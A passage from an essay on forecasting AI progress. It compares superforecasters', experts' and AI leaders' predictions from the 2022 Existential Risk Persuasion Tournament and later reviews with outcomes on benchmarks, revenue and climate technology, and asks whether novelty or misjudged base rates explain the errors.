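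These drawbacks are a reason to use ranges with care, but they don't justify false precision. The ends of a range also need justification and can be as arbitrary as a single number. For a decision, it may be more useful to first state the probability at which the decision would change, then argue about whether the event's probability is above or below it. People who can't agree on a figure may still agree on that.

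### What forecasters expected in 2022

One way to test whether novel events can be forecast is to score forecasters on questions that seemed novel at the time. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, it had 169 participants, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, and rewarded them for accuracy and for giving reasons that helped others forecast better.

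AI experts and superforecasters disagreed widely about the probability of extinction from AI by 2100. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent, with the middle half of the experts between 0.25 and 12 per cent. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent, and three quarters of the superforecasters were at or below 1 per cent. Few participants changed their minds after months of argument. The Forecasting Research Institute later organised a debate among 22 people, in which the concerned side put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent and the sceptical side put it at 0.12 per cent.

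Nobody can score those forecasts yet, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers by mid-2025. The table, based on the institute's post *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, shows the probability each group assigned to AI achievements that later occurred.

| AI result | Superforecasters (%) | Domain experts (%) |
|---|---|---|
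| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3 | 21.4 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2 | 25 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1 | 43.5 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3 | 8.6 |
| Average | 9.7 | 24.6 |

The four results were not independent, because language models improved faster than people expected and this raised all four. The table is therefore closer to evidence of one large forecasting error than of four. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a probability of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500.

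Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Their greater accuracy about AI may therefore be due as much to expecting rapid change in general as to knowing more about the subject.

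Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events, which did not happen, and about quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still not clearly better than extending the trend.

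### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored a later set of forecasts, mostly from 2025, against events up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd judged that a person who expected something in six to 18 months when these leaders said six would have done pretty well.

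| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by end of 2026 | Todd | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by end of 2026 | Todd | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon of 3 hours at 80% success by end of 2026 | most forecasters | reached in April 2026 |
| $90 billion in combined yearly revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by end of 2026 | superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
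| $38 billion in yearly revenue for the largest AI company in September 2026 | *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress | about $65 billion |
| AI solves an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054 | median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years |

Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters on both tests in the table, so the typical forecast was further off than Todd's. Todd had also given AI only a 7 per cent chance of the mathematical breakthrough by the end of 2027.

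Todd chose which forecasts to discuss and had argued in early 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so the review is not neutral. But the misses are large and include Todd's own, and the tournament's AI results show the same pattern. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

### Did novelty defeat the forecasters, or did base rates?

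Nearly all the errors in AI forecasts were underestimates, and people closer to the field made smaller ones. If novelty made forecasting impossible, we would expect errors in both directions and no group to be consistently more accurate than another. The pattern suggests that some of the relevant information was available and that many forecasters gave it too little weight. However, this evidence is weaker than it looks, because anyone who habitually expects fast progress will forecast accurately in a period of fast progress, whether or not they understand it. Company leaders may have been nearly right for that reason, and they also profit from optimism.

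Todd explains the misses more specifically. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or fall back to the older pace, and Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the two. Kahneman and Tversky recommend something similar, moving an estimate towards the historical average. That is good advice over many different series, but it failed in this one because the recent pace continued. Todd had also misjudged the size of gains in test scores. Where progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2 to 4 per cent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20, but Todd had treated it as equal to going from 10 to 12.

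Both mistakes came from the difficulty of knowing which stretch of the past to project, not from using past data at all. A forecaster who took the years since 2024 as the reference class would also have been using a base rate, and would have done better. The rival curves for METR's time horizon also differ in which stretch they project. Past experience served forecasters well on employment and economic output, where new technologies have usually taken years to have a large effect. So reliance on the wrong base rates explains more of the forecasting record than novelty does, at least for test scores and revenue. It explains the mathematical breakthrough less well, because no AI had solved a problem of that kind before and there was no earlier rate to extend. The researchers' median for it looks almost three decades too late.

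New test scores are also only mildly novel. Each is unprecedented, but it extends a series that people have measured for years, and everyone soon learns the result. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts of such milestones can be useful, but warn that the milestones may mean little. Metaculus forecasters gave a 96 per cent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams. Forecasters can learn from results when they arrive. Todd corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and reports more accurate forecasts since then.

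Extinction has no historical series to extend and no past result to learn from, so these errors are poor evidence about whether the extinction estimates are too low. A forecaster who underestimated AI's progress has some reason to expect dangerous abilities sooner, but the errors do not show how dangerous those abilities would be. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and views on long-term risk. The sceptics are therefore right, for now, that nobody has a track record that shows whose extinction estimate to trust. The tournament's next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1 per cent and experts put it at 9 per cent.
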